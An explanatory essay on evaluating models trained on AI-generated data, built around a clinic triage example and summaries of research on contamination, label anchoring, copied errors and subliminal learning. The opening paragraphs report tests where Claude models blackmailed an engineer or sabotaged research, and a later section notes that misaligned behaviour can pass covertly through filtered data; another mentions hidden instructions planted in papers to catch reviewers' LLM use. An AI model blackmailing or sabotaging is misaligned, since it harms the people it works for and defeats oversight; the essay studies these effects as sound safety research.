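*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by harmful means, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 generated scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. More such data, about 85 million tokens (word pieces)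 in all, lowered it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour in that test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training data.

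The team then trained on conversations that looked quite different, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice instead of acting. On the nearby test, three million tokens of this advice matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did better in the audit, the more distant test.

The experiment can't show that dissimilar training data is better in itself, because the advice data also differed in another way. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, and without that step the rate of harmful choices was 19%. The audits were also automated, so the case shows the value of testing far from the training data but isn't evidence that experts have to write the test.

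In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported tests that differed to varying degrees from the same training data. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose well in difficult situations. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

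On the multiple-choice questions used as starting points for the documents, the three copies ranked as expected: the first scored best and the second worst. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In ordinary conversations, the first two copies mostly scored alike, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad examples did better. On tasks where the model acts with tools, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable. A team using only the first set of questions would have concluded that training on the documents had worked.

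Tests that differ greatly from the training cases can also show improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, also from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used generated conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model scored higher than an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gain on the ten evaluations they checked, so the improvement came from what the training rewarded.

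They also trained a version without any conversations about health or science, and it still improved on health evaluations, including one with scoring criteria from physicians. A clinic's developers can do something similar by leaving one kind of complaint, such as problems after surgery, out of the generated training messages and then testing the student on the nurses' messages about it. The student should still do reasonably well on the swollen calf if it has learned to weigh a symptom's course and the patient's history, but will probably miss it if it has learned a list of alarming symptoms.

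## When experts write test cases with AI help

Under the protocol for an expert-written test set, nurses are supposed to work without a language model, but a nurse with 40 messages to write may use one anyway. She might ask a chatbot for a first draft, have it polish or translate her own text, or pick the most realistic of ten messages it generates. A panel member might read a model's suggested label before choosing one. The clinic would still call the set expert-written, although parts of it would resemble the generated cases.

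This can happen even if the chatbot isn't the clinic's own generator, because language models share many habits of wording.

### Wording, choice of cases, and labels

Suppose a nurse writes the message about the swollen calf and asks a chatbot to make this urgent message clearer. The chatbot returns, "I had knee surgery two weeks ago, and my calf has been swollen and warm since yesterday. Should I come in?" The closing-line student got the original wrong but gets this version right. Correct answers on cases reworded by AI are therefore weaker evidence that a student doesn't rely on the generator's phrasing. Machine translation can cause the same problem. The chatbot also removed the patient's guess that he slept on it wrong, so polishing can make a case easier as well as tidier.

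When a nurse asks a model only for ideas and writes every message herself, the wording is authentic but the situations still come from the model. If the model seldom suggests a calm message about a dangerous symptom, the test will contain few of them, and the alarm-symptom student will score well above its true accuracy of 79%. Contaminated selection weakens any claim about cases that the generator leaves out. If the nurse instead picks from messages that a model wrote, both the selection and the wording are contaminated.

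A model's answer can contaminate the labels even when real patients wrote every message. Suppose the panel sees the model's answer first and accepts "urgent" for the rib pain that a doctor has already checked. A student that copied the generator's mistake is then marked right, and one that learned the nurses' rule is marked wrong, so the test can't reliably measure agreement with experts. The clinic could still test for wording cues by comparing a student's answers to the same message before and after nurses reword it, which doesn't require correct labels.

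### How much a contaminated share can hide

Suppose 30% of the test set is contaminated, and a student scores 95% on that part and 75% on the rest. The reported score is

$$0.30\times 95\% + 0.70\times 75\% = 81\%.$$

The six extra points are the contaminated share multiplied by the 20-point difference in accuracy. With 200 cases, the margin of error around 81% is about 5.4 points. With 2,000 cases, it shrinks to 1.7 points, but the score is still six points too high.

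Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two students. A second student that scores 79% on both parts would appear two points worse than the first, although it is four points better on the untouched cases.

If the clinic doesn't know the contaminated share, it can still calculate a range for the student's score on the untouched cases. Assume again that the student scores 95% on contaminated cases. A reported score of 81% then means about 79% on the untouched cases if a tenth of the set is contaminated, but 67% if half is.

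### How often paid writers and experts use AI

In an early study from June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on human summaries from an older study and on summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier attributed 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model, depending on the threshold. With so few summaries, the 95% intervals for these two figures range from 20% to 61%.

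Later figures depend heavily on where researchers recruit. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in summer 2025. Using copy-and-paste records and self-reports, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and many of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts.

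*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language-model use. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. These numbers don't show what share of the text was affected, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Of the 44 who had noticed it, 13.6% said they had kept the affected responses in their data without any special treatment.

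Nurses differ from anonymous crowd workers, and the closest evidence on experts comes from peer review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML, a large machine learning conference that banned some of its reviewers from using language models at all. Three measurements of how many broke the ban gave very different answers:

| Measurement | Result under the ban |
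|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers, which told a model to insert two chosen phrases | about 1.5% of reviews flagged |
| Anonymous survey of reviewers | 22.5% admitted use |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector, on a sample of reviews | 52.2% rated human-written |

The hidden instructions catch only reviewers who upload the paper and leave the phrases in their reviews. The survey left out the reviewers this check had caught, so it may understate AI use. Pangram's figure may overstate it, because detectors often classify text that a model only polished as AI-written, and polishing was the most common use reviewers reported.

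A clinic therefore can't assume that professional status or a clear rule will stop experts from using AI. Futurism reports that Mercor, which supplies expert contractors to AI developers, also caught some of its contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models.

### Labelling with a suggestion in view

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's answer first affects annotators' labels. They recruited 410 crowd workers. In the main part of the experiment, the workers applied 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", to 200 quotes from community conversations about vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

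A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's labels. One group saw them as a list of suggested tags, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted answers in the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
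| GPT-4's F1, scored against the annotators' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two results in the right-hand column come from the group that saw the plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 rose by 0.32 only because the answer key matched them more closely. The annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident and agreed with one another more often. A clinic could mistake that agreement for careful labelling when it was an effect of the suggestions.

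Using a different model for the suggestions offers limited protection. Llama 3.1's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched those of the unassisted annotators (0.44), so suggestions from Llama would also tend to pull a panel toward GPT-4's labels.

Some of the change may have been an improvement, since an annotator choosing among 20 labels can overlook one that fits. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels that could settle this. They also point out that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do.

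A study of radiologists suggests that experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment was designed to mislead the radiologists, so the drop would probably be smaller with an ordinary tool.

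Other results are more reassuring. At ICML, average paper scores barely changed under a randomly assigned policy that allowed limited help from language models, but the policy forbade reviewers to ask a model for its judgment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, though a better classifier might have. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that hiding a model's labels from two annotators lowered agreement only slightly and increased their time by about 50%, but they had worked on only 40 texts with the labels visible.

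To save experts' time, some teams build datasets by showing experts a model's answers. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes one in which experts reviewed and corrected a model's assessments of bias in clinical trials. The paper acknowledges that seeing the output may have influenced the experts and leaves measuring the effect to future work. A clinic that uses such a dataset as its answer key should have a few experts relabel a random sample without the model's suggestions and count how many labels change.

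### Keeping models out of the writing

Asking people not to use a model helps somewhat. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested this in a second experiment, with 720 workers on Prolific, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. Directly asking workers not to use a model, and showing the source text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, together cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

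Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Blocking also removes the best evidence of model use.

Keystroke records preserve that evidence. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who either copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted text into every open question. These rules miss people who retype a model's answer. They would also miss a nurse who reads ten suggestions on her phone and writes up the best one in her own words, so the records don't protect against contaminated selection.

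Asking writers whether they used a model could fill some of that gap if they answered honestly. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by strict checks admitted using one. A clinic may get more honest answers by promising that honesty will have no consequences and by asking, for each message, whether a model suggested the topic, drafted the text, polished it or translated it. Developers could then score the student separately on assisted and unassisted messages.

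Supervised writing is the most direct remedy, and Velutharambath and colleagues recommend considering it when authentic human text is essential. Supervising hundreds of anonymous crowd workers is hard, but ten nurses can write in one room on computers with no internet connection. The clinic also needs to collect their phones and give them topics from its records, so that they don't bring a list of topics from a chatbot.

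Another option is to use patient messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Current models almost certainly did not influence their wording or choice of topics. However, old messages may mention outdated medicines or procedures. Nurses also still have to label them today, so AI could influence the labels.

### Checking labels without an answer key

A label such as "urgent" has no writing style that could reveal AI use. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts *peer prediction*, which scores people by how their answers relate to those of their peers. Its version measures how much two annotators agree beyond what a language model's labels can explain.

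The clinic first has a model label every message. It then takes the messages to which the model gave the same label, $k$, and makes two comparisons between a nurse and a colleague: how often their labels match on the same message, and how often the nurse's label for one message matches the colleague's label for another. With two labels, the nurse's score is

$$s=\sum_k P(k)\,\big[P(\text{match on same message}\mid k)-P(\text{match on different messages}\mid k)\big],$$

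where $P(k)$ is the share of messages that the model labelled $k$.

Suppose two careful nurses each mark as urgent 20% of the messages that the model labels routine, and they agree on 90% of the messages in this group. If their labels were independent, they would match 68% of the time ($0.2^2+0.8^2$), so this group adds 0.22 ($0.90-0.68$) to the score before weighting. A nurse who copies the model marks all of these messages routine. She matches a careful colleague 80% of the time whether they label the same message or different ones, so this group adds nothing to her score.

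Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four labelling tasks, including judgments of toxic comments. They replaced some annotators with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. The method separated the simulated annotators from the original ones with average AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for counting agreements.

In these results, the checker and the copiers used the same model. When the models differed, copied labels often still matched human ones in ways that the checker's labels didn't explain, so copiers could score as if they had labeled the messages themselves. The method also isn't guaranteed in general to catch annotators who form their own view and then blend it with the model's, as a nurse reviewing suggestions may do. A careful nurse who honestly agrees with the model on every message also scores zero. A low score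 therefore doesn't prove that a nurse cheated, but it is a reason to have her relabel some messages under supervision.

### Detectors and edited text

Running an AI-text detector over the finished test set is the easiest remedy, but detectors do worst on the kind of help that experts use most. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) tested four ready-made detectors on English text by GPT-4o, a test where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

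| What the model did | Detectors' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrote a whole Wikipedia article from its title | 92–98% |
| Wrote an opening paragraph, continued a paragraph or summarized an article, using supplied material | 47–73% |
| Rewrote a biased sentence in a neutral tone | 53–56% |

Detectors trained on the rewriting task itself reached about 64% on English sentences and 80% on paragraphs. Training on whole generated articles didn't generalize to other kinds of text. One detector trained this way scored 100% on such articles but 50.2% on a mixture of opening paragraphs and summaries. It had relied on superficial features such as the symbols that mark section headings. The benchmark doesn't cover translation.

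The clinic can estimate how much filtering would help. Suppose 120 of its 400 messages are contaminated, the student scores 95% on those and 75% on the rest, as before, and a ready-made detector flags 56% of the contaminated messages and 44% of the others. Dropping every flagged message would leave about 210 and lower the reported score only from 81% to 80%. A detector that is right 80% of the time on both kinds would lower it to 77%, but would also discard 56 uncontaminated messages. Training that detector would require messages that the clinic knows nurses wrote unaided, and those would make a better test set than the current one.

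## Inherited errors and cases where generator and expert disagree

The score on a test set that nurses wrote and labelled without AI help shows how often a student is wrong, but not where its mistakes come from. To find out whether the student repeats the generator's mistakes, developers also need the label the generator would give each test message.

### Why overall accuracy hides copying

Most of the clinic's ordinary messages are easy, so suppose the generator and the nurses' panel label only 8% of them differently. A student that copies the generator perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 92% against the nurses' labels. A student that learned the nurses' rule but mislabels one message in twelve scores about the same.

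The test cases on which the two labels differ form the *disagreement set*. If it makes up a share $d$ of the test, and the student matches the nurses on a share $a$ of the other messages and a share $e$ of the disagreement set, its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}=(1-d)\,a+d\,e.$$

With $d=0.08$, the difference between copying every one of the generator's mistakes and copying none is worth only eight points, and a few slips elsewhere can cancel it. Here are three invented students on 1,000 messages:

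| Student | Right on the 920 agreed messages | Matches the nurses on the 80 disputed ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copier | 920 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Partial copier | 892 | 28 | 92.0% |
| Nurses' rule, with slips | 846 | 74 | 92.0% |

The test has six steps:

1. Collect real or expert-written cases that played no part in the generator's prompts or the student's training.
2. Have the expert panel label them without seeing any model's answer.
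3. Give the generator the same policy, ask it to label each case several times, and keep its most frequent answer.
4. Pick out the cases on which the two labels differ, and have experts check those labels again.
5. Run the student on these cases and report the share of its answers that match the expert label, the generator label or neither.
6. Repeat step 5 with a student trained on expert labels.

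If a task has only two labels, every wrong answer on the disagreement set matches the generator's label, so a student that guessed at random would seem to copy the generator half the time. Developers should therefore also check the student's error rate on the agreed messages. The student with slips is wrong on about 8% of both the agreed and the disputed messages, which is no sign of copying. The partial copier is wrong on 3% of the agreed messages and 65% of the disputed ones.

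Step 3 assumes that the generator judges a message the same way when reading it as when writing it, which may not be true in a label-first pipeline. Developers can check this by removing the labels from a sample of generated messages and asking the generator to label them again. The model that wrote the messages about caesarean recovery reproduced 98% of the original labels.

An older measure needs only two overall figures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, compared how often the student agreed with its weak supervisor and how often the supervisor was right. If the student agrees more often than the supervisor is right, it must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes, and the difference is the minimum it repeats. The partial copier agrees with the generator on 944 messages, and the generator is right on 920, so the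 student repeats at least 24 mistakes. It repeats 52, so the full breakdown is better when the expert labels exist.

In that study, students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students did imitate errors. Agreement fell as the student became larger relative to its supervisor. The clinic's student is a small encoder trained by a much larger generator, so the clinic shouldn't count on it to correct the generator.

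### Shared mistakes without copying

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) had two language models, Llama and Gemma, label documents using the same written instructions. Of 50 documents that belonged in the category "other", Llama wrongly labelled 15 as assassinations and Gemma nine, all of which were among Llama's 15. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the chance of this complete overlap would have been about two in a million. Gemma did not train on Llama's labels, so the overlap may have come from misleading documents or unclear instructions.

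Step 6 guards against this. The two students should start from the same model and train on the same texts, so that only the labels differ. The clinic could train them on retired test sets, which already have expert labels. Suppose the student trained on generator labels matches the generator on 52 of the 80 disputed messages (65%), and the one trained on expert labels matches it on 20 (25%). The 40-point difference is the part of the copying rate that the generator's labels explain. With 80 messages, its margin of error is about 14 points.

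Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, report both kinds of evidence, though not in combination. Their task was to mark names in text, such as people, places and diseases. They compared a language model's own F1 score with those of two students, both XLM-RoBERTa encoders:

| Dataset | Student trained on clean labels | Student trained on the language model's labels | Difference between the students | Language model itself |
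|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 16.5 | 66.2 |
| CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 14.2 | 74.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 10.4 | 83.5 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 9.4 | 73.4 |

The students trained on model labels scored within about three points of the language model, and 9 to 17 points below the students trained on clean labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that when a student missed a name, the language model had made an error in the same place 79% of the time. The figure was 81% for names with the wrong boundaries, 63% for invented names and 55% for names of the wrong type.

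These overlaps would be more informative next to the same figures for the students trained on clean labels. Some names are easy for any model to miss, and their difficulty probably explains part of the 79%. But the clean-label students made far fewer errors overall, which suggests that many of the shared errors came from the labels.

A clinic with too few expert labels to train a second student can use people as the comparison. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) gives the language model's instructions to two human annotators who have relevant expertise but had no part in setting the correct answers. It treats mistakes that these annotators also make as a sign that the task is difficult or ambiguous. The model's other mistakes are more likely to come from the model itself. If two nurses from another clinic, working from the same one-page policy, also call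 many of the disputed messages urgent, the policy may need rewriting before the clinic attributes the errors to the generator.

### When the expert label is the wrong one

Experts make mistakes too, and the disagreement set collects them. Suppose one nurse labels each message and is wrong 3% of the time, the generator is wrong 6% of the time, and their errors are independent. With two labels, they differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

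$$0.03\times 0.94+0.97\times 0.06=0.0282+0.0582=0.0864.$$

The generator and the nurse disagree on 8.6% of messages, and the nurse is wrong on about a third of those (0.0282/0.0864). A student that got every message right would therefore match the generator on about a third of the disagreement set, and would appear to have copied that share of the generator's mistakes.

The problem grows as generators improve:

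| Expert's error rate | Generator's error rate | Share of cases on which they differ | Share of those on which the expert is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 8.6% | 33% |
| 3% | 3% | 5.8% | 50% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 67% |
| 1% | 6% | 6.9% | 14% |

If the generator is more accurate than a single nurse, the nurse is wrong in most of the cases where they disagree, and a student model that copies the generator in those cases is usually right. Using a panel with a 1% error rate instead makes expert errors a much smaller share of the disagreements, but the panel is still wrong in one of every seven.

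The disputed messages therefore need *blind adjudication*. Experts who have not labeled these messages before see only the text and choose a label. Developers mix in agreed messages so that the adjudicators can't tell which ones are in dispute. If a message proves ambiguous, developers remove it from the disagreement set.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reexamined all 46 records on which o3-mini, GPT-4o or both had disagreed with the human annotators. A significant portion were annotator errors, although most of each model's disputed records were still the model's mistakes. The paper cautions that it did not check the records on which models and annotators agreed, where both could be wrong.

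That warning matters because correcting only the disputed labels can raise the generator's measured accuracy but never lower it. The agreed messages in the adjudicators' pile also help estimate how often the nurse and the generator make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, at rates of 3% and 6%, both would be wrong on about two messages in 1,000. If the adjudicators overturn two of 100 agreed messages, the best estimate is about 18 shared mistakes among all 914 agreed messages, and a student that repeats those mistakes is marked correct. With only 100 messages checked, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 7%.

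### Which mistakes a student learns

A student model does not inherit every labelling mistake its generator makes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from case to case, from systematic errors, which push labels in a consistent direction. If a generator mislabels 8% of messages at random, a student can still learn the right rule from enough examples, because the correct label is the most common one for every kind of message. But if the generator mislabels only 5%, all of them calm messages about dangerous symptoms after surgery, more data will reinforce the mistake.

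Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured the damage on four tasks. They kept the real texts and replaced the original labels with ones from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained RoBERTa classifiers five times on each set of labels and tested them against the original labels. The right half of the table gives the share of test cases on which all five runs agreed.

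| Task | Macro-F1, original labels | Macro-F1, 3B labels | Macro-F1, 7B labels | Unchanged, original | Unchanged, 3B | Unchanged, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Product categories | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Political manifestos | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 89% | 47% | 77% |

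Accuracy barely fell for film reviews, an easy task. For product categories, it fell from 96.3% to 66.1% with labels from the smaller model and to 92.7% with labels from the larger one. For tweets, the larger model's labels were no better for training than the smaller model's.

On the manifestos and tweets, where some classes are rare, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy. With the smaller model's labels, accuracy on the manifestos was 66.0% but macro-F1 was only 41.9. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that the language model and the classifier trained on its labels both did worst on the minority classes. If one in ten of the clinic's messages is urgent, urgent messages are its minority class, and errors on them would barely lower overall accuracy.

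The instability makes copying harder to measure. Only 30% of predictions on the manifestos stayed the same across five runs using the same labels from the larger model. The copying rate in one run may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the next, so developers should average over several runs and report the spread.

Classifiers trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the expected error into two parts. Let $P$ be the true distribution of labels given a text, $P_S$ the language model's distribution and $\hat P$ the student's. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical,

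$$\text{error}\approx \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_S)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,\hat P)\big].$$

More data reduces the student's distance from the language model (the second term) but doesn't change the language model's distance from the truth (the first term).

They also tried replacing some of the larger model's labels with the original ones. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about helped little and made predictions on the tweets less stable. Replacing the labels that flipped when the examples in the prompt changed worked better, raising macro-F1 from 60.6 to 78.0 on the manifestos and from 56.5 to 74.1 on the tweets. These gains recover more than 90% of the loss, although the paper's introduction gives the recovery as only 60–75%. In the clinic, this method would send nurses the messages whose generated labels change with the examples in the prompt. It can't find a mistake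 that the generator makes every time.

The original labels served as both the control and the standard of correctness, so the experiment is a good measure of how much the replacement labels hurt performance. It doesn't show which of the trained model's mistakes were copied from those labels and which were new. Testing on cases where the generator and the expert disagree would separate the two. The labelling models were also small. A current frontier model would make fewer errors, but those errors would not necessarily be less harmful.

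The generator whose labels match the nurses' most often can be the wrong one for a clinic to choose. Li and Cai (2026) proved this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a simple regression on top of a frozen text encoder. Such a student filters out any label errors that its representation can't express and inherits the rest. In one example, the labelling models have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

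Comparing the generators with one another isn't enough to choose between them, because they can share mistakes. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which all the unlabelled evidence is identical but the best weighting of the labelling models is reversed, so some expert labels are necessary to tell the two apart. Their theorem assumes linearity, which a fully fine-tuned encoder doesn't satisfy, so it is only a guide for the clinic. A practical test based on it is to train a small student model on each generator's cases and choose between the generators by the students' results on adjudicated messages.

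### Traits that pass through correct cases

Even if the nurses check every generated message and correct every wrong label, they could still miss something that the student learns from the generator. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data are unrelated to the trait.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the first experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Generators that the team had trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour through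 numbers.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect also works through ordinary sentences with a fixed meaning. Their generator and student were both GPT-4.1 nano. They told the generator to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. They discarded paraphrases that contained words associated with the animal or that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness. They fine-tuned one student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and a control student on paraphrases from a generator without the instruction.

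| Animal | Increase in preference over the control student |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

The student acquired the generator's preference even from sentences that contradicted it. When the generator that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. The control student, trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults, showed no significant change.

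Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and no person systematically checked the paraphrases for fidelity. Another model rejected about 2% of those that passed the filter, so a few hints may have remained. Even so, the result is a warning to developers who reword real patient messages with a language model, because the wording could carry a trait of the model even if the facts and labels are entirely correct.

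Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether traits more complex than a favourite animal can pass from a generator to a student through unrelated data. They trained a generator to count letters in a list of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers of the generator and student, the student reached 59.8%.

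They also trained a generator to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on number sequences from this generator, the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none of those with men's names. This experiment is closer to the clinic's concern, since a generator might judge the same symptom differently in women and men. But the student learned from the generator's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the text alone. None of these experiments trained a classifier on expert labels, so it isn't known whether a classifier would pick up the generator's bias in triage from correctly labelled messages.

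Checking the training labels can't reveal such a trait, but testing the student on independent messages can if the trait changes the student's triage decisions. The disagreement set would include messages where the trait affects the generator's decisions, so it could reveal the trait however the student acquired it.

### Whether the two models have to be related

In Cloud's experiments, the preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested which kinds of relatedness between models matter for this transfer. They used families of small language models that differ in known ways, such as random starting weights or the order of training data. For each pair of models, they trained many students on number sequences from a generator with a favourite animal, and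 counted the runs in which the student preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Relation between generator and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
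| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was far stronger within the same model than between any other pair, but every pair showed some. Between architectures, 774 runs exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229 such runs. One run gained 61 points even though the starting weights and data order both differed. These models had far fewer parameters than a typical generator, so the percentages may not carry over.

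A preference can also reach an unrelated model through ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a generator with a favourite country or religion answered general questions. Filters removed every answer that seemed to mention the favourite, but the preference still passed to other model families. Later investigation found subtle traces of it in the remaining text, which people and language models could often spot by reading. Between unrelated models, then, the trait may travel mostly in the content of the text.

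As in the cross-generator test, the clinic's simplest precaution is to choose a generator and a student from different model families. An encoder such as RoBERTa is from a different family than any of the current large generators. However, a student's benchmark scores sometimes improve more when it trains on text from a related model.

### The dispute over LoRA

Many developers fine-tune language models with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which costs less than updating every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

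$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions it can use.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. With 10,000 number sequences, mainly from Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low ranks and at high ranks, and strongest in between. The best rank was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

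Nief and colleagues also found that subliminal learning depended on the student's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the test left that prompt out. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way for traits to spread.

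In November 2026, Feng and colleagues traced the peak at middle ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 examples from a generator with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

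Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference strongly with 500,000 different examples, but repeating a small dataset 40 times had much less effect. Tang and colleagues independently observed transfer under full fine-tuning in their small models, so LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning. Both sides agree, however, that full fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of number sequences or fewer transfers little or nothing. The 87% figure is also near the top of what a developer would see, because Feng and colleagues reported the result for the learning rate that produced the strongest preference.

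They explain the pattern by *regularization*, meaning anything that keeps a student from fitting its training data too freely, such as a low rank, penalties on large weight changes, or more varied examples. All three increased transfer in their experiments, perhaps because adopting the generator's preference is a simpler way to fit the data than memorizing the numbers.

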